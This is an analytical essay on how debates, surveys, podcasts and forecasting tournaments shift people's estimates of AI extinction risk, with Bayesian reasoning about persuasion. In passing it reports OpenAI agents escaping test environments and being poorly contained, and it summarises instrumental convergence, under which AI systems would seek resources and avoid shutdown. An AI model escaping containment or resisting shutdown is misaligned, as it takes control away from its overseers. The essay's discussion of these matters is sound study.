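The best-known audience vote on AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023, when the Munk Debates put forward the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against.

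Viewers reported that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and about 63% did afterwards. This small swing is uncertain. Some viewers believed that the vote had ended almost level, and one person who attended wrote that the page for the second vote would not load, so fewer people probably voted at the end. Both sides could claim success, because LeCun and Mitchell had gained a larger share of the vote while most voters still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

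LeCun and Mitchell may have argued better. But support could also have dropped four points even if both sides were equally persuasive, because the side that starts with more supporters has more to lose. Suppose that 12% of each camp switched. Out of every 100 people, about eight would leave the majority and four would join it, so support would fall only from 67% to 63% even though twelve people had changed their minds.

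Because the voting page broke, recorded support could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. If 60% of the motion's opponents managed to vote a second time but only 50% of its supporters did, recorded support would also fall to about 63%. Audience members can also distort the result on purpose. If they know that the side that gains votes wins, they can vote against their own side at first and for it at the end.

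The motion was also ambiguous. LeCun argued that AI posed no existential threat because people would make it safe, whereas Bengio and Tegmark thought people had to recognise the threat to make AI safe. Someone who considered the danger real but manageable could have voted either way. The speakers also switched between arguing about whether the threat exists, how soon it might arrive and what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but a listener could agree with her and still support the motion. Some people may therefore have voted according to their opinions about regulation or priorities.

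One viewer who was sceptical of AI catastrophe thought the debate was polite but introductory on all sides, because a serious answer would have required research on AI's capabilities that was too technical for the occasion. Another viewer, more sympathetic to the motion, thought the debate was worth having because it made existential risk a normal subject for public discussion. Prospect complains about this same effect on respectability.

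### The Harvard survey of 2026

A survey at Harvard three years later recorded how individuals' estimates changed, which the totals from Toronto could not show. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk there of about 13 minutes, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

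Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment and told people to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended. The survey before the event received 129 responses and the one after it received 113, and 89 people could be matched across the two.

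Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. For a single person, the same change in the mean would multiply the odds by about 1.3, which is a small update. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Movement depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

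| Familiarity with the arguments | Respondents | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the subject before. Kestin and Soares found that the groups had started with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale does not explain why the experts' estimates didn't move. One possible explanation is that the newcomers were hearing the main arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest another, that the experts could better follow the counterarguments Kestin raised.

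The result for experts depends on only ten people. Two moved down, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a downward trend. None moved up, but that could be luck. If experts moved up as often as people who knew "a great deal", a group of ten would still contain no upward movers about 8% of the time. But longer and more structured exchanges have also moved experts very little, which makes the Harvard pattern more believable.

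Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, which is easy to misread. The ratio compares two explanations of why 29 of the 35 people who moved went up. This result would be 3,734 times as probable if each person had an 83% chance of going up, the rate that best fits the data, as it would be if up and down were equally likely. That is strong evidence that people moved mostly upwards that evening. It isn't evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to multiply one's odds of extinction by it.

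The share of respondents who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among people who had known only a little. The researchers take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But an hour spent mostly with one persuasive speaker could make people just as confident if he were wrong.

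The audience was far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with this title may also be unusually open to its argument.

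Kestin and Soares did not survey a similar group who had missed the event, and they did not survey attendees again weeks later. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker hoped to see, though the survey was anonymous. The researchers also asked the question about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided that she had known less than she thought. This would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

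The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. They acknowledge most of these limits and published the downward movement among experts, which does not help Soares's case. Independent researchers should still repeat the survey with different speakers, including a sceptic.

### Debates on podcasts

Sceptics did speak on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, in September 2026. Bartlett asked four guests to discuss whether AI could wipe out humanity and to each put a probability in an envelope. According to Infobae, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called extinction "a guarantee" if anyone builds a general superintelligence, and Soares wrote "much more" than 10%. The technology critic Ed Zitron wrote zero. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, wrote approximately zero and called the risk a rounding error.

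More than two hours later, Zitron said 1%. Evidence can't raise a probability of exactly zero, so either his zero had meant "too small to mention" or he was answering a different question by the end. The second explanation has some support, because Zitron said the 1% stood for human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, and he still rejected the idea of machines with a will of their own. At most, Yampolskiy and Soares had persuaded him that a different kind of accident was possible.

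McAfee accepted much of the evidence against his position. He said OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents before the Hugging Face attack and that people, himself included, had underestimated AI's progress for years. He then said his estimate had not changed. He also worried about the harm of slowing down, because he expects self-driving cars to prevent at least 90% of the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths he cited.

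McAfee named something that would change his mind about regulation, though a viewer could think he was just defending his position in front of a large audience. He would support regulation if an AI system seized Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, ran people over and could not be switched off for a week or a month. This is a demanding condition, and an advocate of regulation might reply that an AI system capable of it would already be too dangerous to stop, but they would then be arguing about a specific event.

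The speakers agreed more about what to do than about the probability. Zitron agreed with the advocates that AI companies were behaving recklessly, and he wanted to cut off their computing power. Soares wanted a global treaty to monitor large training runs, while Yampolskiy wanted to ban general superintelligence but keep AI systems built for single tasks. Counting changed probabilities would not capture this partial agreement, arguably the most useful result of the conversation.

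Liron Shapira started the programme *Doom Debates* in 2024 to host debates about AI risk. Shapira (2026) describes its mission as helping millions of people see superintelligence as an imminent danger and raising the quality of debate. These aims can conflict, because a host who wants to alarm viewers has less reason to dwell on a guest's best objection. Shapira also thinks that most people already worry about extinction but don't act on the worry, so the programme could succeed with a viewer who started voting on the issue without changing her estimate of the probability of extinction.

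Shapira says that *Doom Debates* has changed minds, including that of the political streamer Destiny, who raised his probability of catastrophe. This is the programme's own account, from an episode that asks viewers for donations. Even if it is accurate, it is hard to judge the programme's overall effect from a few named converts. The programme now releases up to three episodes a week, and a fair count would have to include the guests who did not change their minds and any who became less worried.

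Audience votes can measure interest in a speaker rather than agreement with the motion. *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026) describes a conference in Berkeley in June 2026 where Shapira argued that AI will probably cause extinction and debated challengers one at a time. When half the listeners raised a flag, the next challenger came up. These votes measured how long the audience wanted to hear each challenger, which depends on charm at least as much as on the strength of the argument.

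Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* also returns to the refused challenge from September, in a segment about whether Pinker owes advocates a debate. Pinker arguably owed them a reply, since he had publicly called their scenarios preposterous, but he gave one in writing.

### How to make an audience vote more informative

Organisers could fix several of these problems cheaply. They could survey a randomly chosen half of the ticket holders before the event and the other half afterwards. Comparing the two halves would show the event's average effect, and because nobody would answer the same question twice, nobody would be tempted to look consistent or open-minded. To see how many people moved in each direction, organisers would still need to match each person's answers from before and after, as Kestin and Soares did. A further survey a month later would show how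 much of the change had lasted, particularly if it included people who had wanted tickets but failed to get them.

It is harder to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to an hour with Soares or an hour with LeCun, with the same moderator and the same survey. If each group moved towards its own speaker's view, an upward shift like the one at Harvard would reflect who spoke more than the facts about AI. If both groups moved in the same direction, the arguments on that side would look stronger, though one speaker might still have been more skilful. Researchers could reduce that doubt by repeating the experiment with several speakers on each side.

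Even a well-designed vote records only what listeners believe. Betting on verifiable predictions, as Pinker suggested, would test whether the speakers are right, at least about the near future. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but Alexander and Pinker could bet on what the next generation of AI systems will be able to do, which their letters partly discussed.

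## How a careful listener can be persuaded of something false

A listener can follow an argument closely, find no mistake in it and still end up believing something false. His conviction is good evidence for a claim only if he would rarely have been convinced had the claim been false. Some people are easier to fool than others, and most people are easier to fool on subjects they know little about. The risk also depends on which arguments are presented and who stays to hear them. These factors can produce false reassurance about AI as well as false alarm.

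### How much conviction is worth

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a repost of an older essay, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* as a young man and finding it so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them, for several more rounds. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have proved a theory that ruled out the others. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

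Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness*, which means declining to act on convincing arguments because one can't tell which are sound. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, his conviction isn't evidence that an argument is true (its likelihood ratio is 1), and he should ignore it.

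Most listeners do better than that, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a listener finds 90% of true cases convincing and 60% of false ones. Feeling convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If he started with a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe, a convincing advocate should raise it only to about 14%, and a convincing sceptic should lower it only to about 7%. To justify going from 10% to 90% because he felt convinced, he would need a ratio of 81, so he could find only about one false case in 90 convincing.

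This listener learns more when an argument fails to convince him. This happens in 10% of cases where the claim is true and 40% of cases where it is false, a ratio of 1 to 4, so he should lower his probability that the claim is true from 10% to 2.7%.

Listeners can use Alexander's method to estimate how gullible they are. A listener might read the forecast *AI 2027* and then a good essay arguing that AI will remain a controllable tool. If each convinces him while he is reading it, he has learned that his feeling convinced is weak evidence of what is true on this subject.

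Alexander limits the policy to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about" and trusts his own reasoning almost everywhere else. Even where the policy fits, it is harder to follow on AI risk than on ancient history, because archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, while Turing Award winners disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. A listener who defers to AI researchers as a group ends up near the AI Impacts survey's median of 10%, which is too high to justify dismissing the subject.

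Ignoring clever arguments also leaves people with whatever they believed before. Alexander observes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. People can use the policy to keep whatever view of AI risk their colleagues hold, whether they are engineers among people who laugh at talk of extinction or safety researchers among people who all expect it.

Alexander thinks this caution also has a downside for society. People who never learned it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. His model of caution is the responsible doctor, who ignores exciting new studies until other people have repeated, pooled and filtered them. AI researchers can treat tests of how AI systems behave the same way, but they can't study extinction itself through repeated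 trials.

### Hearing one side's arguments

*Selected arguments* are those someone has chosen because they favour one side, leaving out the opposing ones. They may all be true, in which case a listener who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

Suppose ten independent considerations bear on AI risk, five on each side, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its side. A listener starts at 10% and takes whatever she hears at face value.

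| What she hears | Combined likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate's five | 32 to 1 | 78% |
| The sceptic's five | 1 to 32 | 0.35% |
| All ten | 1 to 1 | 10% |

A listener who knows that the speaker picked the arguments should conclude only that an advocate could find five good points. If a competent advocate could do that whether or not the danger was real, she should keep her estimate at 10%.

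The listener can still learn something from how well the speaker does. Suppose a skilled and motivated advocate would manage five good points 80% of the time if the danger is real and 50% of the time if it isn't. If she starts out 10% confident that the danger is real, hearing all five should raise that to about 15%. Hearing fewer should lower it from 10% to about 4%, because a weak case from such an advocate is evidence against the advocate's side.

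Hearing both sides solves the problem only if both have done similar work. If the sceptic prepared for one afternoon and brings only two of his five points, the naive listener hears five points against two and her estimate rises to 47%. This worry is realistic because advocates have written far more about AI risk than sceptics have. Some advocates reply that a real danger would also generate many arguments, and that they search for flaws in their own case. Selection also works in the other direction, since people who build AI for a living benefit from good reasons to carry on. Someone who gets all her information from them also hears only one side.

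### Predictable changes of mind

Probability theory provides a test that a listener can apply to herself before a debate starts. Write *H* for the claim and *e* for anything she might hear. Then:

P(H) = Σₑ P(e) × P(H given e)

Each term on the right is the probability that she hears *e* and that *H* is true. Adding up the terms for everything she might hear gives the probability of *H*, which is her present estimate. So the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how probable each one is, must equal her present estimate. Good's theorem assumes this rule.

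A listener's belief before hearing a case should equal the average of the beliefs he might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each is. The listener who is convinced by 60% of false cases follows this rule. He starts at 10%, with a 63% chance of being convinced and rising to 14.3%, and a 37% chance of remaining unconvinced and falling to 2.7%. The weighted average is 10%. He can reasonably think his belief will probably rise a little, as long as it would fall further in the less likely case.

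A listener can't reasonably expect a conversation to raise his estimate of AI risk on average. Suppose he is sure that an evening with Nate Soares will take him from 10% to 30%. If that is because he already knows roughly what Soares will say and finds it sound, he should move to 30% now. Otherwise he expects Soares to move him further than the evidence justifies, and he should plan to discount the effect. The same applies to someone who knows that a podcast by a cheerful sceptic always leaves her calmer.

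The average rise of about six points at Harvard doesn't break the rule by itself, because everyone heard the same talk and it may have contained better arguments than they had expected. But if one talk after another raised its audience's estimates by that much, people attending the next one could predict the rise. They would then have to either raise their estimates beforehand or distrust the rise afterwards.

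### Who stays to hear the whole case

Advocates sometimes point out that people who study AI risk in depth tend to become worried. In the essay *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains how this could happen even if the worry were mistaken. How compelling an argument seems to someone depends on its true strength and random error. People who underrate the opening arguments leave, and people who overrate them stay for the next round. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well liked them from the start.

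Suppose that 1,000 people come across an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe.

| First impression | People | Read on | Agree after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Unpromising | 900 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 72 |

Among the 120 careful readers, 60% agree, but they are only 7.2% of the 1,000 people who came across the argument. A better measure is the share who would agree if all 1,000 read to the end. If the 20 doubters who did so were typical of all 900 doubters, about 90 doubters would agree. Together with the 70 other readers who agreed, that makes 160 people, or 16%. An advocate who relied on the 60% would greatly overestimate how often careful reading leads people to agree with her.

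Long arguments make the illusion stronger. Suppose an argument has ten steps and each listener has a 90% chance of accepting each step. Only about 35% will accept all ten. The other 65% will drop out at different places, each rejecting a step that nine in ten people accept. Believers can then answer each sceptic separately and feel that every objection is eccentric, even though most listeners reject the argument.

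Reassuring arguments can also depend on several steps all holding. A sceptic might argue that engineers would notice a dangerous system, that they would report it, that their company or government would act, and that the action would work. If each step has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, there is only a 41% chance that all four hold. Likewise, most regular readers of a newsletter that debunks AI hype probably agree with it, because people who found the first issue glib stopped reading.

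When an argument opens rudely or implausibly, more of the critics who might have found a flaw in its later steps leave early. Those steps then meet fewer objections and look sounder than they are. A movement can benefit from this without anyone intending it.

An argument can be true even if the people who doubted it stopped listening early. Most people who finish a physics textbook agree with it because the physics is right, though many others gave up because it was hard. Agreement among careful readers could therefore reflect a sound argument or the departure of doubters. The same is true of Field's finding that AI experts who know more about safety ideas tend to worry more. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to hear the whole case, including people who thought the opening was silly.

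### Distrusting an argument because of its company

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, thinks listeners have good reason to distrust the case for AI risk even if they can't refute it. He argued this in a conference talk in Zagreb, which he published as *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk.

Cegłowski had an experience like Alexander's with Velikovsky. When he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person" and later recognised himself in Alexander's essay. Stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling as the radio show.

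In his talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", Maciej Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation, their arguments seem irrefutable. Judging a claim by the arguments for it is called taking the *inside view*. Taking the *outside view* means looking at the context instead. In this case, the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult.

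Cegłowski makes both kinds of objection. One of his inside-view objections is that a brilliant machine might not be able to manipulate people, just as Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. From the outside view, he compares belief in superintelligence to a religion, with a godlike being, a promise of immortality, urgency and a need for money. He also distrusts people who feel confident about preposterous conclusions after a long chain of abstract reasoning, and he thinks AI enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having outlandish ideas.

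*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that a weird or crankish appearance is some evidence against a claim. But it argues that "argument screens off evidence from authority". One thing *screens off* another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. A stranger's robes are informative before he speaks, but once he gives good reasons for his claim, they no longer matter much.

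Judging a claim by the reasons given for it works only if the listener can tell whether those reasons are good. Suppose two people glance at the visitors, give their claim a 1% chance, and then find the argument convincing. Both are convinced by 90% of arguments for true claims. The first is also convinced by 60% of arguments for false claims, so her estimate should rise only to 1.5%. The second is an expert who is convinced by only 2% of arguments for false claims, so his should rise to about 31%. Cegłowski's advice suits the first listener and MIRI's suits the expert.

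Alexander's essay only partly supports Cegłowski. It gives people who can't judge an argument a reason to keep their previous view, but it doesn't say what that view should be. MIRI thinks concern about AI risk looks respectable even on the surface, which is easier to defend now than in 2017. Cegłowski admitted then that Hawking took the danger seriously, and Hinton has since joined those warning about it. A listener who judges only by appearances will also notice that many of the people who call AI safe have money invested in it.

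Several of Cegłowski's outside arguments concern how believing in AI risk affects people, such as his claim that it makes powerful men in Silicon Valley behave like comic-book heroes. Even if he is right about these effects, AI could still be dangerous. He also objects to multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities. That is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way, but an advocate who puts the risk at 10% doesn't need to.

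One of his claims is now out of date. In 2016 he said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", and Boing Boing repeated most of that line in June 2026. Researchers can now watch AI systems escape from test environments, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Such incidents let people check some of the intermediate steps in the argument, though they don't show how probable extinction is.

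Cegłowski's own opening example also counts against relying on the outside view alone. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea was bizarre and ended with everyone dead, so someone judging by appearances would have dismissed it. The physicists did the calculation anyway and found an acceptable margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood the relevant laws fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for advanced AI, so a listener has less reason to be confident of either safety or disaster.

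Humour can also produce false reassurance. Cegłowski tells a story about a robot that teaches itself to be so funny that humanity dies laughing, and he says he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against the real argument. The joke would work equally well whether or not that argument was sound.

### Whether a person may refuse to engage

Cegłowski did at least answer the arguments. Some philosophers have asked whether a person who knows that something is true needs to listen to the other side at all. Saul Kripke raised the problem in the early 1970s, and it is now known as the *dogmatism paradox*. It takes only a few steps:

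1. A woman knows that a claim is true.
2. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading.
3. She can therefore know, before she meets any such evidence, that it will be misleading.
4. She has no reason to pay attention to evidence that she knows to be misleading, so she may ignore all of it.

Each step of the argument looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let people protect anything they know from all later discoveries. Gilbert Harman replied in 1973 that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Someone who knows a claim today may no longer know it after hearing a strong objection tomorrow, and then she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the objection. This explains why she shouldn't ignore evidence she already has. It does less to explain why she shouldn't avoid the evidence in the first place, for instance by turning down an invitation to a debate.

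Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people should sometimes refuse to engage with arguments against what they know. He thinks a person can sometimes still know something after hearing an argument against it, even if every step seems compelling and she can't find the flaw. For example, people knew that things move long before anyone could say exactly what was wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. For Fantl, engaging with such an argument open-mindedly means being willing to lose confidence because of it, and someone who knows its conclusion is false should not be willing. She could engage with a closed mind, but that often means misleading the other person, who thinks he has a chance of changing her view.

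Fantl was writing about a dispute that followed a 2016 talk by the philosopher Richard Swinburne. The talk offended many of Swinburne's colleagues, and his defenders complained that the critics attacked him without answering his arguments. If Fantl is right, failing to answer an argument isn't always a fault.

But people who are wrong feel the same way. An advocate who is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone and a sceptic who is sure that it won't can each claim Fantl's permission, and at least one of them would be using it to protect a mistake. Fantl can consistently answer that only people who really know have this permission, but that doesn't help someone trying to find out whether she is one of them.

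On narrow questions with good documentary evidence, such as whether the Hugging Face attack took place, a person can reasonably follow Fantl and ignore an ingenious argument that she can't refute. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% is expressing uncertainty, and should change that number in response to good evidence in either direction.

### Persuasive skill without truth

Experiments with AI systems show that a speaker can persuade people regardless of which side is correct. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates on topics such as school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either a person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political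 affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher (plausibly between 26% and 161%) than in ordinary debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human debater, and human debaters got no measurable benefit from having them. The researchers assigned sides at random, so GPT-4 can't have won by choosing the side with the better case.

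GPT-4 used more logical and analytical language than the human debaters, who told more stories and expressed more support and trust. Someone who guards against emotional appeals but not against logical-sounding arguments would have had little protection. Participants recognised GPT-4 as a machine about three times out of four, but that didn't protect them either.

The effect was still modest. On the five-point scale, the personalised GPT-4 moved people about a third of a point more than human opponents did. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side the researchers had told them to defend. People who argue for a randomly assigned position may therefore come to believe it a little more.

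Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. If debate champions can't match these systems, an ordinary listener shouldn't expect to notice every time one persuades him of something false.

AI persuasion can also correct mistakes. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a short chat, using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Average confidence in the belief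 fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human writing style made a clear difference.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded participants. This is encouraging because it means people can give up a false belief when someone patiently answers their particular reasons for it. But all the participants discussed a belief that the researchers considered wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4o would have been just as good at talking people out of true beliefs. The researchers also kept only people who started at 50% or higher, and gave all of them some version of the correction. Without a comparison group that chatted about something else, part of the drop could be due to people giving less extreme answers the second time.

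The results of the two experiments are consistent if facts are persuasive and speakers choose which facts to present. A chatbot trained by an AI company to calm its customers could cite real safety tests and leave out the failures, while one trained by a campaign group to alarm people could do the opposite. Distrusting the source may not protect listeners, since Boissin and colleagues found that people responded about equally to an AI and to a supposed expert.

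### Ways to guard against being persuaded wrongly

The simplest defence is to wait. Alexander was most certain about Velikovsky before he had read the rebuttals. A listener who waits a few weeks before changing her estimate has time to look for replies and to see whether the argument still seems good once she has forgotten the speaker's voice. Waiting can also be an excuse for doing nothing, and it does harm if the danger is close. She can limit that harm by taking easy steps at once, such as reading more, and waiting before she does anything hard to reverse, such as leaving her job. Someone who works in AI safety and has just been reassured by a sceptic should also wait before quitting.

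She should also look for the best opponent she can find, ideally someone who has spent as long on the subject as the first speaker. In the example with ten considerations, such an opponent brings her back from 78% to 10%. A weak opponent may do harm, because an advocate who wins easily will look stronger than she is. The listener should ask sceptics who they think best represents their side, and ask advocates the same.

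Before the debate, the listener can write down what would change her mind and by how much. This stops her from deciding afterwards that whatever she heard was the evidence she needed. It also forces her to consider evidence in both directions, because if nothing that could happen in the debate would lower her estimate of the risk, nothing that happens there should raise it either.

Suppose she starts at 10% and expects the sceptic to explain how people would notice and correct a loss of control over AI. She writes that a good explanation would take her down to 6% and a poor one would take her up to 13%. These numbers are consistent only if she thinks there is about a 43% chance of a good explanation, since 0.43 × 6 + 0.57 × 13 is about 10. If she is instead 90% sure that his explanation will be poor, then by her own numbers she should be at about 12% before he speaks.

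## Whether months of structured exchange move forecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 and a smaller adversarial collaboration in 2023. In both, people with very different estimates of AI risk recorded their probabilities and argued for weeks or months, but they still disagreed strongly at the end.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and other threats would cause a disaster by 2100. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Participants worked together, and the organisers gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

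The exchange did little to bring the groups together. The median AI expert finished at 3% for extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, so the experts' odds were about six times the superforecasters'. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but that the gap was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so they disagreed mostly about what would happen after that.

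Critics thought the format explained the result. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. In a post-mortem, Damien Laird recalled that his team wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to defend his own view, because he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people considered recent AI progress hype.

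### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

FRI designed its second study partly to answer these complaints. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with only 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts on this side.

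The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other texts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff. Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

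FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### How far the two groups moved

The median estimates moved slightly towards each other.

| | Start | End | Change in points | Odds at the start | Odds at the end | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | −5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0.75 |
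| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 832 | 1.2 |

The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, but the two changes are similar in size, and both small, when measured in odds. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would account for the sceptics' change, and one of 1.33 in the other direction for the concerned group's. The audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard shifted by a similar amount in an hour.

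The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the concerned group's odds were still 208 times the sceptics' at the end, down from 333 times at the start. A sceptic at the median of 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 to reach the concerned group's 20%.

With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's answer, so the individual changes matter. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. So there is some sign that the concerned group became less worried, but hardly any that the sceptics as a group moved in either direction.

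Events outside the study, rather than the sceptics' arguments, may explain much of the concerned group's movement. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the study, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said this response was better than they had expected. One went from 60% to 30%, citing the change in public attitudes and a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. Another had thought harder about regulation and went from 21% to 18%. Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think that AI might take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason.

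FRI had no comparison group that read the same news without talking to the other side, so nobody can tell how much of this small change came from the exchange.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the sides had not engaged with each other enough, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters beyond AI.

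To test the first explanation, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also doubted that AI systems would want to harm people, thought humans could probably keep control, and considered 2100 too soon. When the concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, they gave the first three arguments in nearly the same terms and added that people had controlled other dangerous technologies.

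The sceptics described the concerned group's arguments at least as well. They cited the arguments that AI had progressed faster than forecasters predicted, that past rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented, that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and that commercial incentives discourage caution. They also cited *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals would develop the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. All of these were on the concerned group's own list.

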